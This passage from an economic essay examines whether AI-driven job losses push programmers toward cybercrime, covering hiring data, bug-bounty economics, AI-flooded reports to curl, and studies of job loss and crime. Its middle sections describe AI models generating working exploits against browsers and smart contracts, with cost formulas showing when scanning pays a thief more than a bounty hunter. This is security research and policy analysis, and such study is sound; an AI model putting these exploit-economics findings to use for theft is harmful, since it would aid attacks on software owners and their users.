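| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The researchers explain this with an elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. They estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is low. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights, finished software Y depends on code C and on the human work of checking and launching it, H:

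Y = (½·C⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Before AI, C, H and Y are all 1. If AI raises C to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise Y to no more than 1.26.

Under the formula, 10% more code or 10% more checking would each have added about 4.5% to finished software before AI. With AI, 10% more code adds 0.4% and 10% more checking adds 9.5%. An employer then gains little from hiring another person who mainly produces code, however quickly, and much more from hiring someone who can tell whether the code is right and worth releasing. People usually learn to judge that on the job, which would explain why companies hire fewer juniors even though the tools speed up juniors and seniors alike.

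Demand for software matters too. TPRI (2026), a technology research group at Boston University, argues that AI makes software cheaper and better, and that customers have bought so much more of it that the number of developers has grown. If output per developer rose by a third, companies would need more developers if the resulting price cut raised sales by half, but fewer if it raised sales by only a tenth.

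Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces and found that new apps had multiplied in most of them since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any. A programmer who loses a job and starts selling her own apps may therefore face a saturated market, as spammers have. Extra demand may be stronger for software that companies commission for their own use, which the marketplaces do not include.

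### Experienced workers, security staff and freelancers

Employers are shifting their job adverts towards experienced workers. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that US adverts for entry-level jobs fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while adverts for senior jobs rose by 14.7%. Software job adverts were up by 15% in the autumn, led by senior and AI-related roles, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026).

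Some experienced workers are not doing well, however. In the Indeed data, people with at least three years' experience sent 76% of the applications for entry-level jobs, and people with at least ten years' sent 30%. Some of them presumably lost better jobs. The payroll records also show little sign of a pay boom, so the gain for experienced workers so far is mostly that employers still want to employ them. Starting pay for older recruits rose a little faster in exposed occupations than elsewhere, but the pay of people who stayed with the same employer rose more slowly.

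Security work has the best official job outlook of the occupations closest to cybercrime, though its projected growth has fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that US information security analyst jobs would grow 32.7% from 2023 to 2033. The Bureau (2026) projected 28.5% for 2024 to 2034, and it projects 21.0%, or about 40,000 more jobs, for 2025 to 2035, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. The companies that turned away hacking victims in October 2026 evidently had more work than their staff could handle, which should support pay for people who can investigate attacks.

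System administrators and people who only write code have worse prospects. The Bureau projected that administrators' jobs would fall by 2.6% from 2023 to 2033, according to GIXtools' *10-year forecast shows growth in network architect jobs while sysadmin roles shrink*. For 2025 to 2035, Wagedex, a site that compiles government figures, lists a 7.3% fall in jobs for computer programmers, whom the Bureau counts separately from software developers. These forecasts cover jobs, not pay, and the one for administrators predates the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

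AI also makes it harder for freelancers to prove their skill. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examines an online marketplace where workers send written proposals to clients. Before ChatGPT, clients were more likely to hire workers who sent strong proposals. Once anyone could use AI to write one, proposal quality hardly predicted who got the work, and clients hired less often overall. This probably hurts capable newcomers most, since they have no past clients to point to.

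### Countries where legal pay is low

Gangs recruit much of their labour in countries with lower wages, and economists have studied hiring there far less than in the United States. Programmers in those countries are adopting AI tools. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained software to recognise AI-written code in the public work of 160,097 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions (small blocks of code) in the United States, and that other countries are catching up. *The Capability Transfer* also cites the International Labour Organization, which found that youth unemployment had risen in eight of eleven world regions since 2023, but that finding covers every kind of job and the rise has many possible causes.

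Low wages may slow the replacement of local staff by AI. Suppose AI does a quarter of a developer's work and costs an employer $500 a month. That work is worth $2,800 a month if the developer earns the US median, but only $400 if he earns the $1,600 that the Russian bank's developers took home. The American employer therefore has a strong reason to hire fewer people, while the Russian one has none. However, AI prices tend to fall, which would remove this protection.

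A programmer in the same city who works remotely for American clients has no such protection, because his clients compare his price with the AI's. He may already earn several times the local salary, so losing those clients could cut his w by far more than the 10% or 20% that matters in the administrator's case. But AI can also help him write better English and take on larger projects, and a client who needs someone to check AI's code may prefer a cheap expert abroad to an expensive one at home. Whether he gains or loses overall probably depends on whether clients were paying him to write code or to exercise judgement.

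Beginners and people whose work is mostly routine coding have therefore lost the most legal earning power. Experienced developers can still earn about as much as before, and good security staff can probably earn more. This counts against the third premise, that AI lowers the legal earnings of the same people it helps in crime, because on the underground forums AI mainly helped experienced programmers. The premise fits better for skilled people who lack work, such as a capable graduate who can't find a job, a laid-off Bay Area engineer, or a freelancer abroad who has lost their clients.

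## Selling a software flaw legally or exploiting it

People with security skills can also work for themselves by looking for flaws in other people's software. When they find one, they can report it to the software's owner for a bug bounty, sell it to a broker who supplies governments and makers of hacking tools, or use it to steal. Finding a flaw takes the same skill and time in each case, so comparing these options shows the relative payoff of crime and legitimate work more clearly than comparing salaries does.

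### Three prices for the same flaw

| What the finder faces | Bug bounty | Sale to a broker | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | A reward set by the owner, if the owner offers one | Up to millions of dollars, but only for a working attack on a major product | Whatever the flaw exposes, minus laundering and partners' shares |
| Delay | Until the owner confirms the flaw | Until the buyer has tested the attack | Short for cryptocurrency, longer for bank money |
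| Somebody else finds it too | Usually no payment for the second report | The price collapses once the owner repairs the flaw | It works until the owner repairs the flaw |
| Legal risk | Low for those who keep to the programme's rules | Depends on the country and the buyer | Expected punishment, p·s |

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that in 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone and up to $3 million for a way into Google's Chrome browser. Google's entire bounty programme paid a little over $17 million in 2025, about the price of three iPhone attacks. But brokers pay millions for a reliable attack that nobody else has, which often combines several flaws. An ordinary flaw would sell for far less, and a broker might not want it.

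Duplicate discoveries hurt honest finders more than thieves. Suppose three people find the same flaw in the same week, and it would earn a $10,000 bounty or $40,000 through theft. If all three report it, each has a one in three chance of being first, so the expected bounty is about $3,300. If all three use it to steal and there are plenty of victims, each may still collect $40,000. Their income ends once somebody else reports the flaw and the owner repairs it. AI makes duplicates more common, since many people now run similar tools over the same code.

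### What bounty hunters earn

Google's bug bounty programme, one of the largest in the world, paid out $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than the year before. That would pay only 125 people the median salary of a US software developer. Few bounty hunters can make a full-time living from bounties.

Discoveries are also spread very unevenly among researchers. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found that the number of discoveries per researcher within a programme follows a power law with an exponent of 1.63. About one in 43 of the researchers who find more than a given number of flaws finds more than ten times that number. If the whole distribution followed this curve, the most productive 1% would find about 17% of all the flaws. Earnings may be more uneven still, because a serious flaw pays many times more than a trivial one.

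Programmes also become less rewarding as hunters find more flaws in them. The same study estimated that the expected payoff is proportional to k^−0.45, where k is the number of flaws found. A search that was worth $1,000 after ten discoveries would be worth about $350 after a hundred. Hunters therefore keep moving to new programmes.

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, found that bug bounty hunters valued rewards and learning opportunities most, and reputation among the least. In July 2024 Google raised its rewards by up to 200% for the most damaging kinds of flaw. Reports of high-value flaws increased afterwards, and Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, estimated that the supply of such reports responds strongly to pay. This supports the premise that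 skilled people respond to incentives, but it is weaker evidence about crime, since the extra reports may have come from people who would otherwise have looked for flaws in another company's software.

### curl and the flood of reports

AI first made bug bounties harder to run by letting people write bad reports in very little time. A bad report with a one in 500 chance of winning $1,000 by luck has an expected payoff of $2. Nobody would spend an hour writing it for that, but somebody with a chatbot might spend a minute. If the recipients need half an hour to reject each report, 500 of them take 250 hours.

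The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked people reporting flaws to declare whether they had used AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, that worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting AI use. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. The project had paid bounties since April 2019 and stopped at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

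The reports then became more numerous and much better. In March curl went back to HackerOne, the platform it had used for the bounty, but without offering rewards. By April reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, nearly all of them written with AI. The share that proved to be real vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, at least as high as before AI, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Developers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and more than 20 other projects told him they had seen the same trend. In May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, which Stenberg compared with two months' worth two years earlier in an email of 18 May 2026.

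Ending the bounty probably drove away people hoping for a lucky payment, but AI tools also improved over the same months, and the two effects cannot be separated in curl's case. The supply of good reports rose after curl stopped paying for them. People were evidently willing to report flaws for practice, for publicity or to advertise a tool. This helps curl's users but hurts anyone who hoped to earn a living from such flaws.

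AI companies now also look for flaws for free. On 5 November 2026, a free Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Three were not bugs, and one proposed a fix that would have created the weakness it warned about. Even so, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by late November, well above the roughly 50 Stenberg had predicted in April. Most were probably minor, but one was serious enough that the team brought forward its October release, which fixed 22 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

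Some bounty payers have changed what they pay for. Google, for example, has shifted its Android and Chrome rewards towards the reports it finds most useful. Pesoli and colleagues expect unchecked suspicions to be worth little, and reports with proof, tests and a suggested repair to command a premium. They expect complete attacks to remain a separate and expensive product.

### Cheaper to find, much cheaper to exploit

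The cost of finding a flaw includes the cost of checking all the reports that turn out to be wrong. In the model that Pesoli and colleagues use, the cost per confirmed flaw is

(G + V) / (N·π)

where G is the cost of generating reports, V the cost of checking them, N the number of reports and π the share that are real. They apply this to a two-week search of the Firefox browser with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which produced 112 reports. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, so π was about 20%.

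Anthropic did not publish what the search cost, so the researchers assumed $5,000 to $20,000. Checking each report for half an hour to two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour, would add $5,600 to $56,000. The total is about $480 to $3,450 per confirmed flaw, and checking accounts for more than half of it at both ends of the range. A skilled person who can quickly tell whether a report is right can therefore sell that skill even when the AI does the searching.

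Turning a flaw into a working attack used to be much harder. In the same Firefox project, several hundred attempts costing about $4,000 produced only two crude attacks, on a test version of the browser with some of its defences removed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases, and no other model did so with the same set-up.

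Anthropic has an interest in how its models look, but an outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), reached a similar view of this skill. It combined about 15 security benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use to search for them, and more searching with older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

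Bounties mostly reward finding a flaw, while thieves and brokers need a working attack. If AI makes attacks easy to build, a hunter who finds an ordinary flaw gains a criminal alternative to reporting it. AI complements that hunter's skill but substitutes for the specialists who used to write attacks for others, so their prices may fall. It also helps honest hunters build working demonstrations, which prove that a flaw is real and spare the software's owner some of the checking.

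### Smart contracts, where a flaw has a price

Nobody knows exactly what a flaw is worth in most software, but smart contracts are an exception because they are programs that run on a blockchain and hold cryptocurrency themselves. A flaw can be worth whatever it lets a thief withdraw, and *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that such thefts are often instant and irreversible. People who find flaws can earn money legally by claiming bounties or entering audit contests, in which independent auditors compete to find flaws within a fixed period.

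Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built a system that lets language models write attacks on smart contracts and test them on a simulated copy of the blockchain. It produced working attacks on 26 of the 36 contracts they tried, all of which thieves had already robbed. The attacks took $9.33 million in simulation, though one contract accounted for $8.59 million of that.

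They then asked who would profit if a thief and a bounty hunter both used such a system on every new contract. Each scan costs c = $3. A fraction ρ of contracts, one in 1,000, has an exploitable flaw, and each side gets there first half the time. The thief takes the full value at risk, V, while the hunter receives a bounty worth a share b of it, typically 10%. The expected profit per scan is

thief: ρV/2 − c

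hunter: ρbV/2 − c

Setting each profit to zero gives the break-even contract value, which is 2c/ρ, or $6,000, for the thief and 2c/(bρ), or $60,000, for the hunter. If contracts are worth between those two figures, only thieves can make money by scanning them. The thief's advantage also grows over time, because a $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for about 3,300.

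The calculation leaves out labour, laundering and the fear of prison, and it assumes that the tool never misses a flaw. But a test on contracts with no known flaws gave a result close to the assumed rate. On 3 October 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic's research fellowship, ran two models in simulation on 2,849 recently launched contracts. Each model found two new flaws, a rate of about 0.07%. The attacks would have taken $3,694, and running GPT-5, the cheaper model, cost $3,476.

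A thief would have made $218 before labour costs. A hunter receiving a 10% bounty would have collected $369 and ended up with a net loss of more than $3,100. In practice nobody received a bounty, because one developer did not reply and the researchers found no way to contact the other. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money from the first contract. Four days after the model found the second flaw, a real thief used it to take about $1,000.

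Later models do far better on contracts that are known to be vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues had three models attack contracts that thieves robbed after the models' training data ended, and together the models took $4.6 million in simulation. Cheng and colleagues repeated the exercise in May 2026 with 12 contracts robbed since the start of the year. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, 75% more than the next best model. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the amount the best models can take has recently doubled every 0.7 months.

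That rate is a poor guide to future income because the total depends mainly on how much money the robbed contracts held. In the earlier test, two contracts accounted for 92% of it. The researchers also gave the models contracts with known weaknesses, so the takings don't account for the cost of searching through hundreds of sound ones. A model that already breaks into every contract in a benchmark can improve little on it.

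### What would close the gap

Cheaper AI lowers the hunter's and the thief's thresholds by the same proportion, so by itself it does not reduce the hunter's disadvantage relative to the thief. The table uses the formulas of Gervais and Zhou and adds the case of an owner who scans a contract before launch. The owner faces no race and protects the full value, so scanning pays when ρV exceeds c. The $1.22 in the second row is the average cost of a scan in Xiao and colleagues' test.

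| Cost per scan | Thief breaks even at | Hunter with a 10% bounty | Owner before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $6,000 | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| $1.22 | $2,440 | $24,400 | $1,220 |
| $0.30 | $600 | $6,000 | $300 |

Gervais and Zhou conclude that either bounties must approach the full value at risk or defenders' costs must fall tenfold while attackers' do not. Free scanning of the kind Anthropic gives curl would be one way to achieve that reduction for defenders alone. The last column suggests that owners are better placed than hunters to search for flaws. However, owners have an incentive to search only if they bear the loss, and the money in a smart contract often belongs to its users.

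Owners also need to be able to repair the flaws they find. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) tested AI agents on real smart-contract thefts. The best set-up exploited 43.7% of the flaws it attempted, but the best repair rate was 23.4%.

Bounties can work without matching the thief's takings, because a thief also bears expected punishment and moral cost. If a person finds n flaws a year, each worth V, an honest report pays as well as theft when the bounty is

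V − (p·s + m)/n

If the administrator from the first section, whose expected punishment and moral cost total $18,000 a year, finds five flaws in a year worth $20,000 each if exploited, she would need a bounty of $16,400 for each, or 82% of its value, to do as well by selling them legally. Her colleague with a moral cost of $60,000 would need only $7,400, or 37%. A 10% bounty is enough only for someone whose expected punishment and moral cost total at least $90,000 a year. Laundering costs would lower all of these figures a little.

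An 82% bounty would cost the owner nearly as much as the theft. It might also tempt a developer to plant a flaw and have a friend report it. A more realistic aim is to pay enough honest people to search first, since most of them would never steal. Raising the bounty from 10% to 50% would cut the hunter's threshold from $60,000 to $12,000. That is still twice the thief's threshold, but it would make many more contracts worth searching.

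### The race to repair PHP

For ordinary software, someone who finds and reports a flaw also depends on how quickly the owner can repair it. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws. Each could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

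But attackers could use the flaws before they were repaired, while the finders had to wait. The finders and PHP's developers had planned to publish the details together, but *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the details leaked early. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the fixes came out, according to *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026). Several security companies also saw attempts before the release, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). These reports don't show how much money attackers made. On 26 October researchers disclosed another serious flaw, which would get no emergency fix, according to *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

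Publishing a fix can help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. The security company Searchlight Cyber found a flaw in July 2026 and saw public demonstrations of an attack within hours of the fix. Real attacks followed in less than two days. A quick offender can therefore make money from flaws other people discovered, without paying to search for them. His rivals can do the same, so they all compete for the sites that have not yet installed the fix.

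Attackers never exploit most software flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite the security company VulnCheck, which found that by the end of 2025 attackers had used only about 1% of the vulnerabilities published that year. They also cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon, in which attackers got in through stolen or guessed passwords in 22% of breaches and through software flaws in 20%. Criminals choose the cheapest reliable way in, so a flaw is worth no more to them than a stolen password that would give them the same access.

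## Whether people turn to crime when legal pay falls

The argument that AI tips skilled people towards crime depends on them responding to a gap between criminal and legal pay. Google's bug hunters responded strongly to higher rewards, but they were choosing between legal ways of earning money. The best evidence on moving from legal work into crime is about men without a college education and workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs.

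Economists measure the response with an elasticity, the percentage change in crime divided by the percentage change in legal earnings. If earnings fall by 10% and crime rises by 5%, the elasticity is −0.5. The size of the elasticity depends on how many people are close to their threshold. A small pay cut would lead the administrator to accept the criminal offer, but her colleague with the $60,000 moral cost would refuse it even with no legal income. An elasticity measured in one group may therefore be quite wrong for another.

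### Pay cuts, layoffs and crime

Gould, Weinberg and Mustard (2002), in *Crime Rates and Local Labor Market Opportunities in the United States*, followed 705 US counties from 1979 to 1997. They tested whether crime in a county rose more, relative to the national trend, when the wages of men without a college education fell more in its state. Those wages fell by 23% nationally between 1979 and 1993. They estimate that this fall explains 43% of the rise in property crime over those years, after adjusting for changes in the population, and 53% of the rise in violent crime.

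Crime can also affect wages, for example by driving employers away. To separate this from the effect of wages on crime, Gould and colleagues predicted each state's wages from its initial mix of industries and national trends in those industries. A state with many car factories loses jobs when carmakers nationwide employ fewer unskilled men, regardless of local crime. Some of that national decline came from new technology, so the method also gives indirect evidence on automation.

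Bennett and Ouazad (2016), in *Job Displacement and Crime*, followed 102,376 Danish men who were at least 30 years old in 1990 and had worked at the same firm for at least three years. They compared men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with men who did not. Before the layoffs, the men who lost their jobs were no more likely to offend than the others. In the year of the layoff, their chance of committing a crime that led to a conviction rose by 0.52 percentage points, from about 1.33% to 1.85%. Four years later it was still 0.46 points higher. Most of the increase was in property crime.

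*The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022) compares 4.9 million dismissed men with men of the same age, pay band, time in the job, industry and state who kept their jobs. For men dismissed in mass layoffs, the yearly chance of prosecution rose by 23% and stayed higher for four years. Prosecutions for economically motivated crimes rose by 43%. Arrests of people caught in the act, which leave less to police discretion, rose even more, so the increase probably doesn't just reflect police watching unemployed people more closely.

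The table shows how much crime rises in each study for a 10% fall in legal earnings.

| Estimate | Property or economic crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| US counties, year-to-year changes | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| US counties, wages predicted from industry trends | 12.6% | 25.3% |
| Brazilian men after mass layoffs | 10.8% | 4.2% |

The figures are less exact than they look. The margin of error on the 12.6% estimate includes zero. The Brazilian figures come from dividing the rise in prosecutions by the 40% fall in earnings, but Britto and colleagues warn that losing a job affects people in ways other than through pay. In the United States, violence surprisingly responded more than theft. One reason may be that the police statistics record only the most serious offence in each incident, so an assault during a theft counts only as an assault.

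Research linking technology directly to crime has mostly concerned unskilled workers. The economists Mocan and Unel combined research on crime and on technologies that raise demand for skilled workers, and studied how unskilled workers' earnings affect how likely they are to commit crimes. So far, AI is instead hurting young people in jobs that often require a degree.

### Cash, free time or stress

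Losing a job reduces a person's income, gives them free time and causes stress. Brazil's unemployment insurance helps separate these effects. A worker who had claimed benefits after an earlier layoff could claim again only if at least 16 months had passed between the two layoffs. Britto and colleagues compared workers who narrowly met this rule with those who narrowly missed it, two groups that were otherwise alike.

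Eligible workers were 21% less likely to face prosecution in the six months after the layoff, although this estimate is only marginally significant. They committed less crime even though they worked 39% fewer months over that period and so had more free time. Free time is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

The simple comparison of payoffs doesn't explain the result either. Benefits stopped when a worker took a new formal job but not when the police arrested him, so if anything they made legal work less attractive relative to crime. In the yearly test, money a person receives whether or not he offends adds the same amount to both sides, so it doesn't change the comparison.

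The main proposed explanation is that people ran out of cash. When benefits expired, arrests of people caught in the act immediately rose 36%, even though recipients knew the date in advance. Sons living with a dismissed parent were also 18% more likely to face prosecution, although their own jobs and pay had not changed. Stress probably contributed, since offences with no financial motive, such as traffic violations, also increased.

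The yearly test can account for this if moral cost depends on need. A dollar is worth more to someone who can't pay the rent, so it takes fewer dollars to overcome her reluctance. If a shortage of cash lowered the administrator's moral cost from $15,000 to $12,000, crime would be worth $25,000 to her and she would accept the offer, even though her legal and criminal pay hadn't changed.

Lost income cannot fully explain why crime rises after layoffs, because it also rose in Denmark, where unemployment benefits were generous. In *The Effects of Job Loss on Crime*, Rose (2018) found that property crime and domestic violence both increased sharply among former prisoners in Washington State after they were laid off. He concluded that economic incentives were an important cause, but the increase in domestic violence suggests that stress also played a part.

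### Whether the results apply to programmers

In Denmark, the increase in crime after job loss came mainly from men with no more than a high-school education, and Bennett and Ouazad report on VoxEU that university graduates did not commit more crime, while in Brazil the effect was the same at every level of education. But the Brazilian workers averaged about ten years of schooling, so few can have been university graduates, and the Danish result is the better guide to experienced engineers.

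The Danish study is a poorer guide to beginners, because every man in its sample was at least 30 and had a settled job. In Brazil, losing a job had the largest effect on young workers and recent hires, who tend to have little saved. Benefits cut prosecutions by 30% among workers under 30 and had no significant effect on older ones. AI has reduced hiring most among people aged 22 to 25, who have the least to fall back on.

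Britto and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil”* (2022) shows that fraud made up only 3.7% of prosecutions, and that robbery and drug offences rose most after layoffs. Someone who urgently needs money can commit a robbery the same day. Ransomware is a poor way to get money quickly, because a beginner must first obtain access and persuade a gang to accept him. Simpler online crimes, such as lending a bank account to a fraudster, may attract more people who urgently need cash.

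A person with a good reputation has more to lose from a conviction, but long unemployment reduces that loss. If losing her job cut s, the administrator's loss if punished, from $300,000 to $225,000, crime would become worth only $750 more to her at a 1% chance of punishment. Losing her salary would have a much larger effect.

If the published elasticities held for programmers, the number of new offenders would be modest. Suppose a country has a million young programmers, one in a thousand commits crime for money, and the whole group's expected legal earnings fall by 19%. The lower estimate for US property crime implies about 100 more offenders, and the Brazilian estimate about 200. The Danish result for graduates implies none. But a hundred programmers who turn to crime could do much more harm than a hundred shoplifters, especially if AI multiplies what each can do.

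### What criminal job adverts show

The most direct evidence comes from adverts on underground forums. Kaspersky found that the number of résumés and vacancies doubled between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, and was at the same level a year later. The median job seeker was 24, and 69% named no preferred field. Résumés made up 55% of posts in 2025, and Kaspersky attributes this to global layoffs and an influx of younger candidates.

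These counts do not show that layoffs caused the increase. The doubling includes vacancies as well as résumés, so part of it may reflect gangs trying to hire more people. Kaspersky does not report how many applicants had recently lost a job. A laid-off programmer would presumably offer to program, while a 24-year-old who will take any work may never have had a skilled job. If layoffs were the cause, posts should also have kept rising after early 2024, when prospects for young programmers in the United States were still getting worse. This last point is weaker than the others because many forum users live elsewhere.

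The sample is also small. Kaspersky's 2,225 posts cover ten quarters, or about 220 per quarter, so the trend could change if one forum closed or one busy recruiter arrived. Many of the posts may never have led to a job, let alone a crime.

Kaspersky's account of how quickly gangs hire may matter more than its counts. Its analyst Alexandra Fedosimova says criminal employers advertise job offers within 48 hours and no HR interviews. The median laid-off technology worker in the United States now takes 4.7 months to find a job. For someone whose savings will last two months, the difference in speed could matter as much as the difference in pay.

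### Informal workers who mostly stay out of crime

Many programmers already work close to online crime without committing it. *The Role of Informal Workers in Online Economic Crime* (Paquet-Clouston, 2021) studies people who do IT jobs outside the regulated economy and find clients through online platforms. Criminals can hire them for legal tasks such as building a website. If low pay and easy access were enough to draw people into crime, these workers should be among the first to turn to it.

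She interviewed 21 experts, who described three conditions that lead people into online crime: a lack of legal opportunities, little fear of punishment, and some way of drifting into it. She also analysed a private chat log of small operators. They complained about unreliable partners, shrinking business and irregular payments, and they tolerated shady activities.

For a wider view, she looked for users of an informal labour platform who were also active on crime-oriented sites. These users, whom she called drifters, were few and hard to distinguish from others on the platform, so a worker's behaviour there would be a poor predictor of who was at risk. She followed 109 of them over several years and found that they tended to favour informal work over crime.

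Criminals also had reason not to rely on these workers, who were expensive to find, replace and supervise. If a gang can use AI to build its website, it has less need to hire a freelancer, who then loses both the income and a possible route into crime. The study's data are from before ChatGPT, so they show how such workers behaved when there was more demand for routine coding.

### Testing the layoff hypothesis

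Hughes and colleagues end their study of underground forums by suggesting that AI's most important effect on cybercrime may be layoffs that push skilled, legitimate developers into fraud and other underground schemes. They do not test this idea.

The evidence behind the hypothesis that falling legal pay pushes people towards crime is mixed. Forum users complained in 2026 that freelance work was becoming scarce, which is what the hypothesis would predict for people on the edge of legal work. But prices for software sold underground were also falling, so a newly unemployed developer who turned to selling it would enter a shrinking market just as that work was becoming less profitable.

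The strongest test would repeat the Brazilian study for programmers, linking payroll data to criminal records and comparing people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar people who did not. It would need a very large sample. Suppose prosecutors charge one programmer in 10,000 with computer crime each year, and a layoff raises that rate by 43%, as it did for economic crimes in Brazil. Among 100,000 laid-off programmers, prosecutors would charge about 14 instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among a million, they would charge 143 instead of 100, which would be hard to explain by chance. The study would still miss offenders whom the police never identify.

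Forum records could provide a faster test. Researchers could check whether new accounts from a country rise soon after its technology companies announce layoffs, compared with countries that had none. Seized forum databases sometimes contain email or network addresses that would help show which country users are in. Researchers could also ask arrested offenders when they last had legal work and whether they lost it before their first offence, since some people lose their jobs because they started offending.

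In 2005–06 the Danish labour authority randomly chose some insured unemployed people in two counties for an intensive job-activation programme. Andersen's *Unemployment and crime* used this experiment to study the programme's effect on crime. A government that retrained laid-off programmers could run a similar experiment by allocating places by lottery if too many people applied.

### Why equal payoffs lead to different choices

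Most people who lose a job do not commit crimes. In Brazil, dismissal raised the yearly chance of prosecution from about 0.52% to 0.64%, so more than 99% of dismissed workers were not prosecuted in a given year. Moral objections to crime explain much of this, and so does the influence of other people. In the Danish study, single men responded about three times as strongly to losing their jobs as other men did. A partner's income probably helps, and a partner may also disapprove of crime.

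Friends can make crime seem more or less wrong. *The Rise of Youth Cybercrime*, a brief from the American think tank New America, describes a typical path for a teenager. He asks for help with a video game, someone messages him privately and shares a script, and he then does small tasks whose purpose he may not know. Eventually he is invited to a private group. He never compares a year of crime with a year of legal work, and by the time he understands what the group does, leaving it would mean losing his friends.

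The brief reports that belonging is among the main motives in 55% to 75% of youth cases. These figures are rough, but Hughes and colleagues saw something similar on forums, where newcomers valued the company of other hackers as much as their knowledge. For someone who enjoys the group, m is negative. A layoff can't explain why a 16-year-old with no salary joins, but poor prospects in legal programming may give him less reason to leave at 22.

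It is less clear whether the effect of job loss on crime depends on where people live. In Denmark, job loss raised crime about twice as much in the most unequal quarter of municipalities as in the least unequal quarter. In Brazil, the effect barely varied with local homicide rates, inequality or informal employment. For online crime, location may matter mainly because it affects local wages, the risk of arrest and whether a person knows anyone already involved.

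### Income support and jobs

Among policies that improve people's legal options, unemployment insurance has the strongest evidence of reducing crime, but the results vary. Besides the Brazilian result, Britto and colleagues cite Rose's finding that a 10% increase in benefits reduced reoffending among former prisoners by 5.4% over the nine months after they lost a job. The later version of the Danish study, summarised by Pedersen (2019), in *Job Displacement, Unemployment, and Crime*, found that benefits did not significantly offset the effect of lost income on crime. It also found that crime was lower while claimants had to take part in job-search or training programmes, and that it spiked when benefits ended.

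Few of the programmers at risk would gain much from existing unemployment insurance. Brazil's scheme replaced about 80% of pay, while California's maximum benefit is about 17% of the median US developer's salary, and graduates who have never had a job cannot claim. If people turn to crime because they are short of cash, a small payment to unemployed graduates may do more good than a larger one to laid-off senior engineers.

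Summer jobs do not appear to reduce theft. Davis and Heller's *Rethinking the Benefits of Youth Employment Programs* reports two randomised trials that offered young people in Chicago supported summer jobs. Arrests for violent crime fell sharply, but later employment did not improve, and property crime if anything rose over the next two to three years. The jobs may have taught participants to avoid fights without changing what they could earn.

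A programme that led to a lasting skilled job would, by contrast, raise w directly. If a hiring scheme increased the administrator's chance of employment from 80% to 95%, her expected legal earnings would rise from $24,000 to $28,500. She would then stay in legal work even if criminal take-home pay rose by 10%. No comparable trial has tested this with programmers. A subsidy would also be wasteful if most of the people it reached would never have offended.

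### Diversion and legal protection

Diversion schemes try to redirect young hackers before they have a criminal career. Britain's Cyber Choices, which the National Crime Agency coordinates, explains the law on hacking and directs young people to legal training and work. Hack_Right, created by the Dutch police and prosecution service, works with young first-time offenders, who learn where the legal limits are, make amends and get help from professionals in using their skills legally. Both schemes can raise w through contacts and training. They can also offer another source of status and friendship, which probably matters more to teenagers.

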